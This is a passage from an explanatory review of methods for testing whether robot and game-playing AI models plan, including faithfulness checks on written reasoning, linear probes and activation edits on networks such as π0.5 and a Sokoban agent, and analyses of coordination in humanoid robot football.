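Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels for training the critic and also scored the final results. Its judgements matched those of the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. But the planner may also have learned to suit quirks in Gemini's scoring that a different judge might not have.

The checks can't establish faithfulness. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road. One model writes that the tree is in the way and the next lane is clear, and changes lane because of what it wrote. Another chooses the lane change directly from the image and writes the same explanation. Both pass all five checks. If the evaluator overwrites the reasoning with "the road is clear, keep lane", only the first model will follow it.

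Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is still necessary for faithfulness, because each step in a faithful model follows from the one before. This assumes that the steps follow sensibly. If a model hallucinates a red light, includes it in its reasoning and brakes because of it, the model fails the first check even though its text determined its action. A failed check is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but not necessarily of unfaithfulness. The checks on the path are the most relevant to faithfulness, since a car that speeds up after its model has written "slow down" is not acting on that text.

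The researchers also edited hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. The planner trained with the critic responded appropriately in both text and path, with the two in agreement, in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for a newer version of Alpamayo. That is the reported 1.6-fold gain, but it amounts to about five scenes compared with three, too few to show a reliable difference.

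When the path and text are scored separately, the planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its text in 18.2%, so the path responded without the text in at least nine of the 66 scenes. Unless Gemini scored those scenes wrongly, the image influenced the path without going through the stated reasoning. Adding a hazard is a weaker test than overwriting the text, because the changed image reaches both the text and the path, and the two could change together even if neither affected the other.

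### Checking the outcome before acting

A robot can also use its stated plan to reject unsuitable movements. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained the VLA model π0 to write a short plan for each stage of a task, such as picking up a can of soup. For each stage, the model proposes ten sequences of actions, and copies of the simulator predict the result of each. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o judges to match.

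On familiar tasks, this system succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs, depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, it succeeded in 45% of runs, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. Both the number of proposals and the way of choosing among them matter. A rival method also drew ten proposals but scored them with a learned estimate of their value, and its success rate on the new combinations stayed at around 15%.

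Wu and colleagues call the match between plan and outcome "faithfulness", but overwriting tests a different property. Even if π0 ignored its text completely, it could happen to propose one sequence that fits the plan, and the selection step would then make the robot's action depend on the text. The complete system also meets the three conditions for planning. An evaluator who tested π0 without the selection step might find neither dependence on the text nor planning.

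The check is limited as evidence of reflection. GPT-4o compares the outcome with the written plan but doesn't test whether the plan suits the situation, so the check would make a robot with a mistaken plan carry it out more reliably. The predictions also came from the same simulator in which the robot acted, so they were much more accurate than those a real robot could expect to make. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the scene to predict outcomes.

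### Removing the imagined future

The same reasoning applies to a world-action model that generates a picture or video of the future before moving. If its imagined future drives the action, removing it should change what the robot does. In ReflectVLM, removing the imagined future barely affected the success rate.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a world-action model built on the same video generator. Two imagined the future during the run, either before or while choosing actions. The third, Fast-WAM, learned to predict video in training but chose its actions from the current image alone. The fourth never trained on video prediction. The table also includes results from *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026), which compared the Fast-WAM design with a version that imagined the future first.

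| Test | Future imagined first | Imagined together with actions | Not imagined during the run | No video prediction in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan: RoboTwin, two-armed tasks | 91.3% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 83.8% |
| Yuan: standard LIBERO tasks | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| Kapoor: unfamiliar simulated tasks | 96.7% | – | 9.2% | – |
| Kapoor: unfamiliar tasks on a real arm | 80.0% | – | 13.3% | – |

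In Yuan and colleagues' tests, training the model to predict future video improved its performance, but having it imagine the future during a run barely changed the average result. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the version without video training succeeded in only 10% of runs, far behind the other three versions. Leaving out the imagined future during a run cut the time per decision from 810 to 190 milliseconds.

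The averages hide large differences between tasks, however. Imagining the future first lowered success at pressing a stapler from 93.5% to 53.5%, but raised success at moving a stapler onto a pad from 70.5% to 87.0%. The researchers also trained each version separately, so their results show that a robot can do these tasks without imagined futures, but they don't show that a robot with imagined futures ignores them. To test that, an evaluator would have to change the imagined future inside one trained model, for example by inserting a video in which the arm reaches for another object.

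Kapoor and colleagues used the same video generator and got the opposite result on unfamiliar tasks. They trained one version that imagined the future and one that didn't on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot movements, then tested both in places and on tasks absent from it. Without an imagined future, the robot sometimes handled the wrong object, or abandoned the right one after a missed grasp. Asked to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three, while the version that imagined the future placed all three in 85%.

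Task familiarity probably explains much of the disagreement. When Kapoor and colleagues trained and tested both versions on the standard LIBERO tasks, they also found almost no difference (98.5% and 97.6%). On altered tasks, the gap widened to about 3 points when they trained the video and action parts in two stages, and to about 7 points when they trained them together. But the version without imagined futures never put a cube in a bowl in the DROID simulation, a result so poor that this version may also have learned badly from such varied data. Evaluators who remove imagined futures only on familiar tasks may miss their importance.

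A large loss would still not prove that the robot plans, because the version that imagined the future before acting generated only one future and then worked out movements to match it.

Removing the picture does not necessarily remove the prediction either. Kapoor and colleagues' own model, iWAM, runs the video generator's network once and uses its internal activity to choose actions, without completing a picture. In the DROID simulation, its success rate was close to that of the version that generates full pictures, and it took about a sixth of the time. A robot that displays neither text nor images may therefore still use information about a particular future, and an evaluator can look for that information only in the network's internal activity.

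## Looking for plans inside the network

A network that doesn't write out or draw its plan may still form one in its internal activity, the thousands of numbers it computes between receiving an image and issuing an action. Researchers can search this activity for a plan, watch the plan change, and overwrite it, much as they overwrite written reasoning. But these numbers are unlabelled, so researchers have to guess what form a plan would take and then check that the network uses what they found.

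The most complete demonstration comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. Nobody had programmed it to search, but networks of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, which does search.

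### Reading the plan

The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, in steps that Bush and colleagues call ticks. The board stays the same between ticks, so any change inside the network comes from its own computation.

The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, so for each square they looked for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each label could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers let it play 3,000 puzzles and labelled the squares afterwards.

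They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each possible answer k, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers g for a square by a list of 32 weights and adds up the results:

scoreₖ = wₖ · g.

The probe chooses the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, it has only 160 weights. The probe has to be small because everything in Sokoban is visible, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the solution from the board itself, and its success would then show nothing about the network.

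As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. On 1,000 new puzzles, the probes trained on the network's activity did far better. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the baseline a lot but made little difference to the probes trained on the network's activity. The network had evidently already combined information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the relevant square.

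### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected paths between boxes and targets. Over successive ticks and moves, some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In one puzzle, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to.

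These revisions are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the probe results because they are individual examples that the researchers interpreted by eye.

The team also made the player stand still for the first five moves of each of 1,000 puzzles, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. During the pause, the decoded plans became better predictors of what the player later did. Networks of this type also solve more puzzles after such a pause.

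A search would benefit from extra time in this way, and an evaluator can run the test without access to the network's activity. But the benefit alone does not prove planning, because the network may need several ticks to carry information across the board or to settle on a learned response to a familiar layout. A pause may also help a physical robot by giving a rolling cup time to stop. A VLA model that keeps no activity between time steps cannot think for longer about a still scene, because it repeats the same computation at each step.

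To link the benefit of the pause to the decoded plans, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves, up to 50 million. The copies with more clearly decodable plans also gained more from the pause. This would be expected if the plans produced the benefit, but the clarity of the plans and the benefit could also both have risen because the network was improving at everything.

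### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network used these plans, the researchers altered them while it played. To make it represent "left" at a square, they added the probe's weights for "left" to the network's own numbers:

g′ = g + w(left).

The edit raises the probe's score for "left" by w(left) · w(left), which is always positive. If the network uses the same pattern as the probe, the player should act as though it had planned to go left there. If the probe found only a side effect of the plan, the edit should not have this effect.

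The team built 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the player took the short route. They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a single direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits using random weights of similar size.

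| Layer edited | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random weights varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The evidence is therefore clearer for the player's route than for the box's route, especially in layer 1. In the examples shown, the decoded plan after an edit continued along the rest of the long route, although the researchers had specified only its first direction. The network must have filled in the remaining steps itself, which it would not do if it only followed an arrow on the nearest square.

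Together, the three steps make a strong case that this network plans. But Sokoban is a small, fully visible world in which every move has a predictable result, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. A robot arm has no squares to label, and its camera may not show everything that matters. The researchers also had to choose what to look for, so if their probes had failed, the network might still have been planning in some other form. They report similar evidence from a second game and from a different type of network, but leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

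### Information that does not control the action

Evaluators need to do more than decode something that looks like a goal or a plan, even though training a probe is much easier than editing a running network. *Encoded but Not in Control* shows why. It tested two VLA models and two world-action models in scenes with several objects within reach, changing the instruction to name a different object while leaving the scene as it was.

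| Setting | Model | Went for the old target | Went for the new target | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

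Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the newly named object almost perfectly, in both simulated and real scenes. This is less impressive than the Sokoban result, because the probes read the activity at the instruction's words, which include the object's name. A probe on the raw instruction would probably have done about as well. Still, the result shows that the networks retained the name during processing.

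The models did respond to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the Goal tasks fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Naming a different object also changed the actions that the researchers decoded from intermediate layers, but usually not enough to change which object the arm went for.

The researchers looked for the reason in attention, which lets each part of the network draw information from other parts. They estimated that the instruction supplied 26% to 28% of the information reaching π0.5's action-generating part on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and about 2% on RoboTwin. For GR00T N1.7, the share ranged from 12% to 23%. In one example, they changed π0.5's target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the arm picked it up.

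Training on robot tasks also changed how activity in π0.5 was organised. Before this training, the activity for different instructions grouped by the object each instruction named. Afterwards, in the middle layers, it grouped mainly by scene. This fits the idea that the network had learned to infer the task from the scene.

The paper acknowledges that none of these measurements establishes the cause. A single word can specify an object, so a small share of attention may be enough. To find the cause, researchers would have to redirect the attention, or edit the target represented in the network's activity, and see whether the arm switched objects.

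The size of a change inside a network can mislead in the same way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measured how much different wordings changed activity in the action-generating part of VLA models, and how much that activity affected the action. The two measurements did not match for direction words in GR00T N1.7.

### Predictions of the future in robot models

A network can encode the name of a target without encoding a plan for reaching it, and some researchers have looked for information about what will happen next. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how the model's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 time steps. Probes on the network's intermediate activity did better than probes on the encoded scene alone in all four groups of LIBERO tasks. The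 researchers conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model.

A more modest explanation is that the probe could predict the next camera image from the arm movement the network is about to make. Much of what changes in the image is the arm itself, and a network that is about to move the arm left already represents that movement. The probe could therefore work even if the network predicted nothing beyond its own action. Molinari and colleagues did not alter the network's activity to test whether the robot used the information the probe found.

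Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, separated what the robot was about to do from what other actions would do. They took 404 moments from a simulated task with two mugs, ran 32 different chunks of actions from each, and recorded where the mugs went. Their probe had the form

predicted movement = zᵀ M s,

where z summarises the network's activity, s summarises the candidate actions and M contains the fitted weights. Because the formula multiplies z by s, the same action can have different effects in different situations. On new episodes, the probe explained 90% to 98% of the variation in how the mugs moved. A simpler probe, which assumed that an action had the same effect everywhere, explained 80% to 95%.

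OpenVLA-OFT's activity therefore contains information about how a particular action would affect nearby objects. But the researchers supplied the candidate actions, so the network may never compare the outcomes of several actions on its own, even if it contains enough information to do so.

The same doubt applies to *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trained a robot policy to predict its next chunk of actions as well as the current one. On a RoboTwin task, probes then located an object's future position with an average error of 9.45 pixels, compared with 15.76 for the same policy without the extra training. On a second benchmark the errors were much closer, at 2.48 and 2.67 pixels. A search program that used the policy's internal activity to rank candidate movements came within 5 cm of its goal in 29.5% of attempts, compared with 17.8% without the extra training. The training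 made that activity more useful for planning, but the policy does not run the search when it controls a robot.

Researchers can test whether a robot model uses its predictions by erasing them. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* applied this test to Fast-WAM, which predicts video only during training. Fast-WAM's deeper layers contained more information about the future than those of an identical model trained only on actions. The researchers then isolated the part of the future that could not be predicted from the robot's action and position, which excludes the arm's own predictable movement.

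If a direction w, scaled to length 1, carries the information, the edit

g′ = g − (w · g)w

removes it and leaves the rest of the activity intact. The researchers removed several such directions from what the action-generating part of Fast-WAM received. The resulting change in its actions was smaller than the normal variation between runs with different random numbers, and about the same as after erasing random directions. Fast-WAM's activity contained predictions that its actions hardly used, which may help explain why generating the future during a run made so little difference in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

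The team also built RelayWAM, which adds a connection that passes predictive information to the part that generates actions. The same erasure clearly changed RelayWAM's actions, especially in layers 12 to 20 of 30. Training on future video raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 15.6 percentage points with the connection and only 5.2 without it. RelayWAM's actions therefore depend on its predictions, but these results do not show that it compares alternative futures.

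Networks can also contain unused information about their own failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on successful runs of π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remained. A separate monitor compares this estimate with the elapsed time and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind. The monitor rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real tasks. However, π0.5 itself may carry on even when the monitor detects a failure. Decoding signs of failure from a robot's network therefore does not show that the robot noticed the failure, let alone reconsidered its plan.

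### Edits on physical robots

No one appears to have altered a decoded multi-step plan in a physical robot and shown that the robot carried out the new plan. Researchers have so far changed simpler things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of a real arm controlled by π0 by editing internal directions associated with properties such as speed and direction of movement. *SteerAct* (2026) lists speed, direction and short movement patterns among the properties that earlier edits have targeted.

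Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed a way to make the smallest edit that keeps a decoded quantity within a chosen range. If a probe with weights w reads a value of v and the upper limit is m, the edit adds

(m − v)w / (w · w)

to the activity whenever v exceeds m. If the probe reads a height of 12 cm and the limit is 10 cm, its reading after the edit is exactly 10. The robot obeys the limit only if its actions depend on the same information as the probe. With π0.5, the method improved how well a simulated arm and a real one kept to such limits, without spoiling their tasks.

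Editing a network's activity can shift a robot's arm without changing which object it is heading for. In simulation, Jeong and colleagues repeatedly edited OpenVLA-OFT's activity to bring the gripper closer to a yellow-and-white mug or keep it further away. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 24.1 cm from that mug with one edit, 29.8 cm with the other and 26.9 cm with no edit. In all three cases it was still heading for the white mug, the first object in its task.

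Jeong and colleagues found that adding the probe's direction to the activity, as Bush and colleagues had done, achieved at most three quarters of the possible effect, and often much less. To get the full effect, they had to account for how the last part of the network turns activity into movement. An edit may therefore fail because it was in the wrong form, even if the network does use the decoded information.

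The tools can also disrupt the robot by themselves. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features and can rebuild the activity from them. When they rebuilt OpenVLA's activity at two of the layers they tested, without changing any feature, its success rate in simulation fell from 68.0% to almost zero, even though the rebuilt activity preserved more than 99% of the variation. The same procedure did little harm to π0.5. An evaluator who edits a feature and sees the robot fail therefore needs a control run in which the activity passes through the same tool with no edit.

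*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes the physical experiment closest to reflection, which used a navigation robot. An operator watched for moments when the robot had stuck with a wrong choice or was going in a loop. An edit to the network's activity then pushed the model to reason in words instead of choosing its next action directly. Over 40 trials in eight scenes, the robot recovered from 59.3% of its failures. In a separate test, random edits made the model reason in at most 3% of cases, compared with 20% to 100% for the real edit, depending on the condition.

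This edit switched reasoning on but did not specify a new plan, and the operator had detected the failure. Placebo re-runs from the same failures would show how many of the recoveries the edit caused.

*Encoded but Not in Control* and the Sokoban study suggest how to test for planning on a real arm. Suppose a robot has to clear a spoon, a cup and a bowl from a table into a narrow box, and has learned to take the cup and bowl in either order. While it reaches for the spoon, the evaluator uses a probe to decode whether it will pick up the cup or the bowl next, and checks that the same kind of probe cannot do this from the camera image and instruction alone. The evaluator then changes the decoded choice from the cup to the bowl. If the robot finishes with the spoon and goes to the bowl, the decoded choice probably controls its next step. It would be much stronger evidence of a plan if the robot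 also put the spoon in a different part of the box to leave room for the bowl, because it would have adjusted an earlier action to suit a later one.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes another method, which doesn't require researchers to guess what a plan looks like. They inject a network's activity from one task while the robot carries out another, then check which task the movements resemble. This can show that the injected activity controls the movement, but not what information that activity contains. The two tasks also need clearly different movements. With one model, X-VLA, the movements were too similar to tell apart in 60% of the time steps.

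### What access each step needs

An outside evaluator may be able to run only some of these tests. Reading a network's activity requires more access than watching the robot, and editing that activity requires control over the software while the robot is moving.

| Step | Access to the model | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give it extra thinking time | None to the network's activity, but the controller must keep running while the robot waits | A scene that stays still, and a model that carries its computation forward |
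| Decode a possible plan | Permission to record internal activity | Labelled runs (3,000 games for Sokoban, 300 successful runs for the simulated progress probe) and a baseline probe on the raw input |
| Watch the plan form | Recordings from several layers and every internal update | Cases in which the plan has to change before the robot acts |
| Alter or erase the plan | Permission to change internal activity during a run | Repeatable starting conditions, random edits of similar size and a run through the same tool with no edit |
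| Follow the plan's development in training | Saved copies of the network from different stages of training | The same tests on each copy |

Developers have released the weights of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, so outsiders can record and edit the models' internal activity. Usually only the developers can provide copies from earlier in training. When an agent-as-policy system uses a closed commercial model, the evaluator normally sees only the model's text and tool calls, so testing its internal activity requires help from the company that runs it.

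## Judging coordination in robot football

In the summer of 2026, the RoboCup robotics competition in Incheon, South Korea, staged the first football match between two teams of eleven humanoid robots. B-Human, from Bremen in Germany, played HTWK Robots, from Leipzig. Both teams used robots from Booster Robotics, as Smith (2026) reports in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*.

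A spectator at a robot football match sees robots spread out, send one player to the ball and pass to each other. These movements could come from assigned roles, with rules written by programmers that give every robot a place and a task. They could also be learned reactions, with a network that maps the positions of the ball and the other players to the robot's next movement. Or the robots could have a joint plan. One or more of them would consider possible sequences of actions for several players and predict where each sequence would lead. The players would then carry out their parts of the best one.

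### How B-Human's robots divide the work

In *B-Human '26*, Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) describe their own team's software, so the origins of the robots' behaviour are unusually clear. The robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). A trained network also finds the ball and the other robots in the camera image. But people wrote the team behaviour, and its structure resembles that of robot football software from more than 20 years ago. Ubbo Visser, president of the RoboCup Federation, credited new hardware and "the new level of intelligence provided by AI" for the progress in humanoid football. B-Human's robots use that intelligence mainly to move and see, and much less to cooperate.

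The software's strategy for each match contains several tactics, each of which is a list of positions on the pitch. Tactic 112, for example, has one defender, one midfielder and two forwards. Each robot votes for a tactic in its messages, and the majority wins. In a tie, the lower-numbered player's vote decides. The robots change tactics only when the ball has been beyond a certain line for long enough or the number of available players changes. The whole team may therefore move up the pitch together because a timer has run out, even if it looks as if a captain had called the players forward.

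Each robot then uses the distance from every player to every position to find the assignment of players to positions whose longest walk is as short as possible. Suppose robot A stands 1 m from the left position and 5 m from the right one, while robot B stands 5 m from the left and 8 m from the right. Sending A left and B right would take only 9 m of walking in total, but B would walk 8 m. The software sends A right and B left, so each walks 5 m. To a spectator, A might look considerate for leaving the nearby position to a teammate farther away.

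Each robot calculates who should stand where for the whole team, using the locations the players last sent, so the robots don't need to negotiate. For its own location, it uses its last message even when it has a newer estimate, so that its figures match its teammates'. As long as no messages get lost, all the robots reach the same answer. Ten outfield players allow more than 3.6 million assignments, and B-Human uses a standard shortcut to find the best one in less than a millisecond. However, each assignment only lists who stands where, with no sequence of actions or prediction of how the opponents would respond.

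Normally one robot at a time goes for the ball. Each player estimates how long it and its teammates would need to get behind the ball, facing the opponents' goal, and goes if its own time is the shortest. A player that has to get up first adds time to its estimate, and the current ball player gets a bonus so that two robots don't keep swapping. Two players can still go for the ball together if their estimates disagree. Hasselbring and colleagues preferred this to nobody going, and tuned the system accordingly. Two teammates running to the same ball therefore don't prove that a team has no division of labour.

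Each of the other players looks for the best spot in its own part of the pitch, using a rating that depends on its role. A defender, for example, rates a spot higher if it is between the ball and the defender's own goal, and lower if it is in the path of a teammate's shot.

Passing comes closest to planning. The robot with the ball rates every teammate except the goalkeeper by

value of a pass = P(the pass arrives) × P(a goal follows from there).

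The first estimate depends on factors such as how close opponents are to the ball's path. The second depends on the receiver's distance from the goal and how wide the goal appears from there. Suppose a pass to the left has a 70% chance of arriving and would then give a 40% chance of a goal. Its value is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A safer pass is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a direct shot is worth 0.2, so the robot passes to the left. The software gives the previous choice a small bonus so that the robot doesn't keep switching between options.

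The possible plan here is a pass followed by a teammate's shot. The robot predicts the result of both actions and acts on the comparison, so it meets the three conditions for planning, although it looks only two actions ahead and uses formulas that people wrote. It is more doubtful that the plan is joint. The design that Hasselbring and colleagues describe has no step where the passer and receiver agree on the pass. The receiver uses its own ratings to find a promising spot, and its calculations fit with the passer's because the same programmers wrote both.

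The players' messages include their positions, destinations and votes, as well as information about the ball. The league allows each team 12,000 messages per match, or two per player per second in a 20-minute game with five players per team. An evaluator with access to the messages could check whether the passer announces its chosen pass before the kick and whether the receiver then changes its movement. An announcement followed by such a change would be the most direct evidence of a shared plan. Winning is not evidence of a shared plan, because B-Human won all its regular matches in its division in 2026 with the rules described here.

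### DeepMind's two-a-side players

The fullest published set of tests of learned teamwork in football comes from an older study. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to play two against two and measured how their coordination developed. The players existed only in simulation, and the study is now out of date as a record of what robots can do, but an evaluator can still reuse its tests.

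The simulator gave each player the positions and velocities of the ball and the other players directly, so the players did not need cameras. They could not send messages. Training had three stages:

1. The researchers used 1 hour 45 minutes of recorded human football movements to train a low-level controller, which turns a short-term intention into realistic joint movements.
2. Players practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target. The researchers condensed the results into general skills that guided the next stage.
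3. Populations of 16 players learned from full matches. They received rewards for goals, for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, but none for passing or spreading out.

The last stage took six weeks. In every match, the two players on a team were copies of the same network.

To find out how much a player's behaviour depended on the objects around it, the researchers used a measure called counterfactual policy divergence (CPD). They put a player in a scene, moved one object b to a random place, and compared the player's action probabilities before and after:

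CPD(b) = E[Σ p′(a) ln(p′(a)/p(a))].

Here p(a) is the probability of action a in the original scene, and p′(a) is its probability after the move. The sum is over all actions, and E is the average over many scenes and moves. The real players chose among continuous movements, so the sum becomes an integral, but two actions are enough to show how to read the result.

Suppose a player steps left with 80% probability and right with 20%. If moving the ball reverses these figures, the divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83. If moving the teammate changes them only to 72% and 28%, the divergence is about 0.018, so the ball has about 45 times as much influence. If moving the teammate changes them to 50% each, the divergence is 0.22, and the ball has less than four times as much influence.

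The DeepMind players went through a similar change. After about five hours of training, the ball's divergence was 40 times the teammate's and 700 times either opponent's. By the end of training, it was less than 5 times the teammate's and 10 times either opponent's. The ratios fell at least partly because the other players' divergences had risen substantially.

These results are good evidence that the players had become sensitive to their teammates, but they don't show what purpose the sensitivity served. A player that swerves only to avoid a collision would also have a high divergence, and so would B-Human's hand-written passing formula, because moving a teammate changes the best pass. Liu and colleagues also measured divergence only at the first moment of a game, so the results cannot show whether a player was following a sequence of actions.

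### The five-second passing task

Liu and colleagues set up a five-second game in which a pass should help. One attacker, the passer, starts deep in its own half with the ball nearby. Its teammate starts near the centre line, on the left or right wing with equal probability, and two defenders start in the middle. The score is the share of games in which the passer kicks the ball forwards and towards the side where its teammate is.

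A player that always kicked forwards and ignored its teammate would choose the correct side about half the time. Early in training, the score fell below 50%, so the passer tended to kick away from its teammate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the players had not yet learned to coordinate and were trying not to obstruct each other. If so, they were already responding to their teammates, though not by passing, and a score below 50% can also be evidence of sensitivity.

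By the end of training, the score had risen to 60%, which is a weak preference. A player could reach 60% by deliberately aiming at its teammate's side in one game out of five and choosing a side at random in the others. The score also doesn't measure whether the ball arrives. On physical robots, a preference this weak would be hard to detect. If a robot chose the correct side in 12 of 20 trials, the 95% interval would run from about 39% to 78%, and even 60 correct kicks out of 100 would only just rule out chance.

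In the same task, the researchers examined the player's value function, a network that estimates future reward. The pass-value correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, measures whether the estimate for scoring is higher when the ball travels towards the receiver than when it travels away. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training, and by the end it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both the passer and the receiver.

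Liu and colleagues conclude that the players understood the benefit of kicking towards a teammate. The correlation shows that training had linked a teammate's possession with later goals. But that link is a cached value, like those in the devaluation experiments, so it is not evidence that the player predicted a pass, a run and a shot. The value function is also part of the training process, while a separate policy network selects the movements during a match, so the player may kick towards its teammate without using the value estimate.

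In one recorded play, a player kicked the ball from deep in its own half, then scored with a second kick. The reward for moving the ball towards the goal contributed noticeably to the value at the first kick, and the reward for scoring became important around the second. One would expect this pattern from a player that moves the ball forwards whenever it can and shoots when it has a chance, but one play is weak evidence for this.

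### Spreading out and predicting the game

The study's division-of-labour statistic is the share of time when exactly one player on a team is within 2 m of the ball. It fell during the first day of training, when both players chased the ball, and later rose above 0.85. By then, one player typically went for the ball while the other often ran up the pitch.

This score may not reflect teamwork, because a simple reaction, such as keeping away when the teammate is closer to the ball, would produce the same result. So would a teammate that had fallen over at the far end of the pitch. The passing figures are also weak evidence of coordination, because the researchers counted any two consecutive touches by teammates as a pass, even if the ball reached the second player by luck. By the end, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 m, and about 40% of the passes travelled more than 10 m.

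The researchers also borrowed a statistic from human football that estimates how likely the receiver's position is to lead to a goal. This estimate rose during training, although no reward directly encouraged it. The players had evidently learned useful positions by trying to win, though they could have learned to take them by reacting rather than by planning.

In another version of the training, Liu and colleagues added direct rewards for teamwork, namely for kicking towards the teammate and for covering more of the pitch. Most of the behaviour statistics hardly changed, the ball moved towards the goal about 30% more slowly, and the players did worse overall. Evaluators should therefore measure coordination even when developers have rewarded it.

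The researchers also examined the players' internal memory, using the kind of linear probe described in the previous section. They could tell which of the two teammates was closer to the ball more easily from this memory than from the raw input. But they could tell whether a player's teammate had fallen more easily from the raw input, perhaps because that information mattered less to how the player acted. A team like this might respond poorly when one of its members drops out.

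To test for predictions, Liu and colleagues trained probes to forecast later events, such as whether a kick would lead to a pass or a goal, from the memory of five versions of their best player. Forecasts from the stronger versions were more accurate, and players trained by four different methods showed the same pattern. But they averaged the accuracy over all the events, so the result does not show how well the players anticipated passes. As with OpenVLA, the probes may also have relied on the player's own next movement. Liu and colleagues did not alter the memory to see whether the players would act differently.

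These tests neither demonstrate a joint plan nor rule one out. The players' networks carry information from one moment to the next, like the Sokoban network that was found to plan. Researchers could use the same decoding and editing on the players' networks to see whether changing a plan such as "pass to the right wing, then run forward" also changed what the teammate did.

### Players that react without teammates

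In August 2026, news outlets reported that a robot had scored against a human goalkeeper, and Tageblatt's *Studie* (2026) mentioned the goalkeeper in its headline. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot. The paper appeared in *Science Robotics* on 19 August, according to 财经网's *加速进化机器人登顶Science Robotics人形机器人特刊* (2026).

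A single network controls the robot, a Booster T1 about 1.2 m tall. Its inputs are the state of the robot's body, the ball's position, whether the ball is visible, and the goal's position and orientation. It gets no information about teammates, opponents or the goalkeeper, so the robot isn't aiming for the gap when it puts the ball out of the goalkeeper's reach. As long as the goalkeeper doesn't touch the robot or block its view, the robot should move in the same way whether the goalkeeper is at the left post, at the right post or absent, so the counterfactual policy divergence for the goalkeeper would be zero.

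Wang and colleagues say that the robot occasionally beat the goalkeeper but do not give a number. In their main shooting tests, it scored about 80% to 90% of the time from positions near the goal, with ten attempts from each position. They acknowledge that the controller can't coordinate with teammates or respond to opponents.

The robot can look as if it thinks ahead. When the ball rolls out of view, the robot turns in the direction the ball went. The researchers trained its network to estimate the ball's true position from the last second of observations. When they hid the ball for about 0.3 seconds, the robot kept going and completed its kick. After about 0.6 seconds, it gave up and turned round to search. Estimating where the ball is now requires a short memory but no comparison of future actions.

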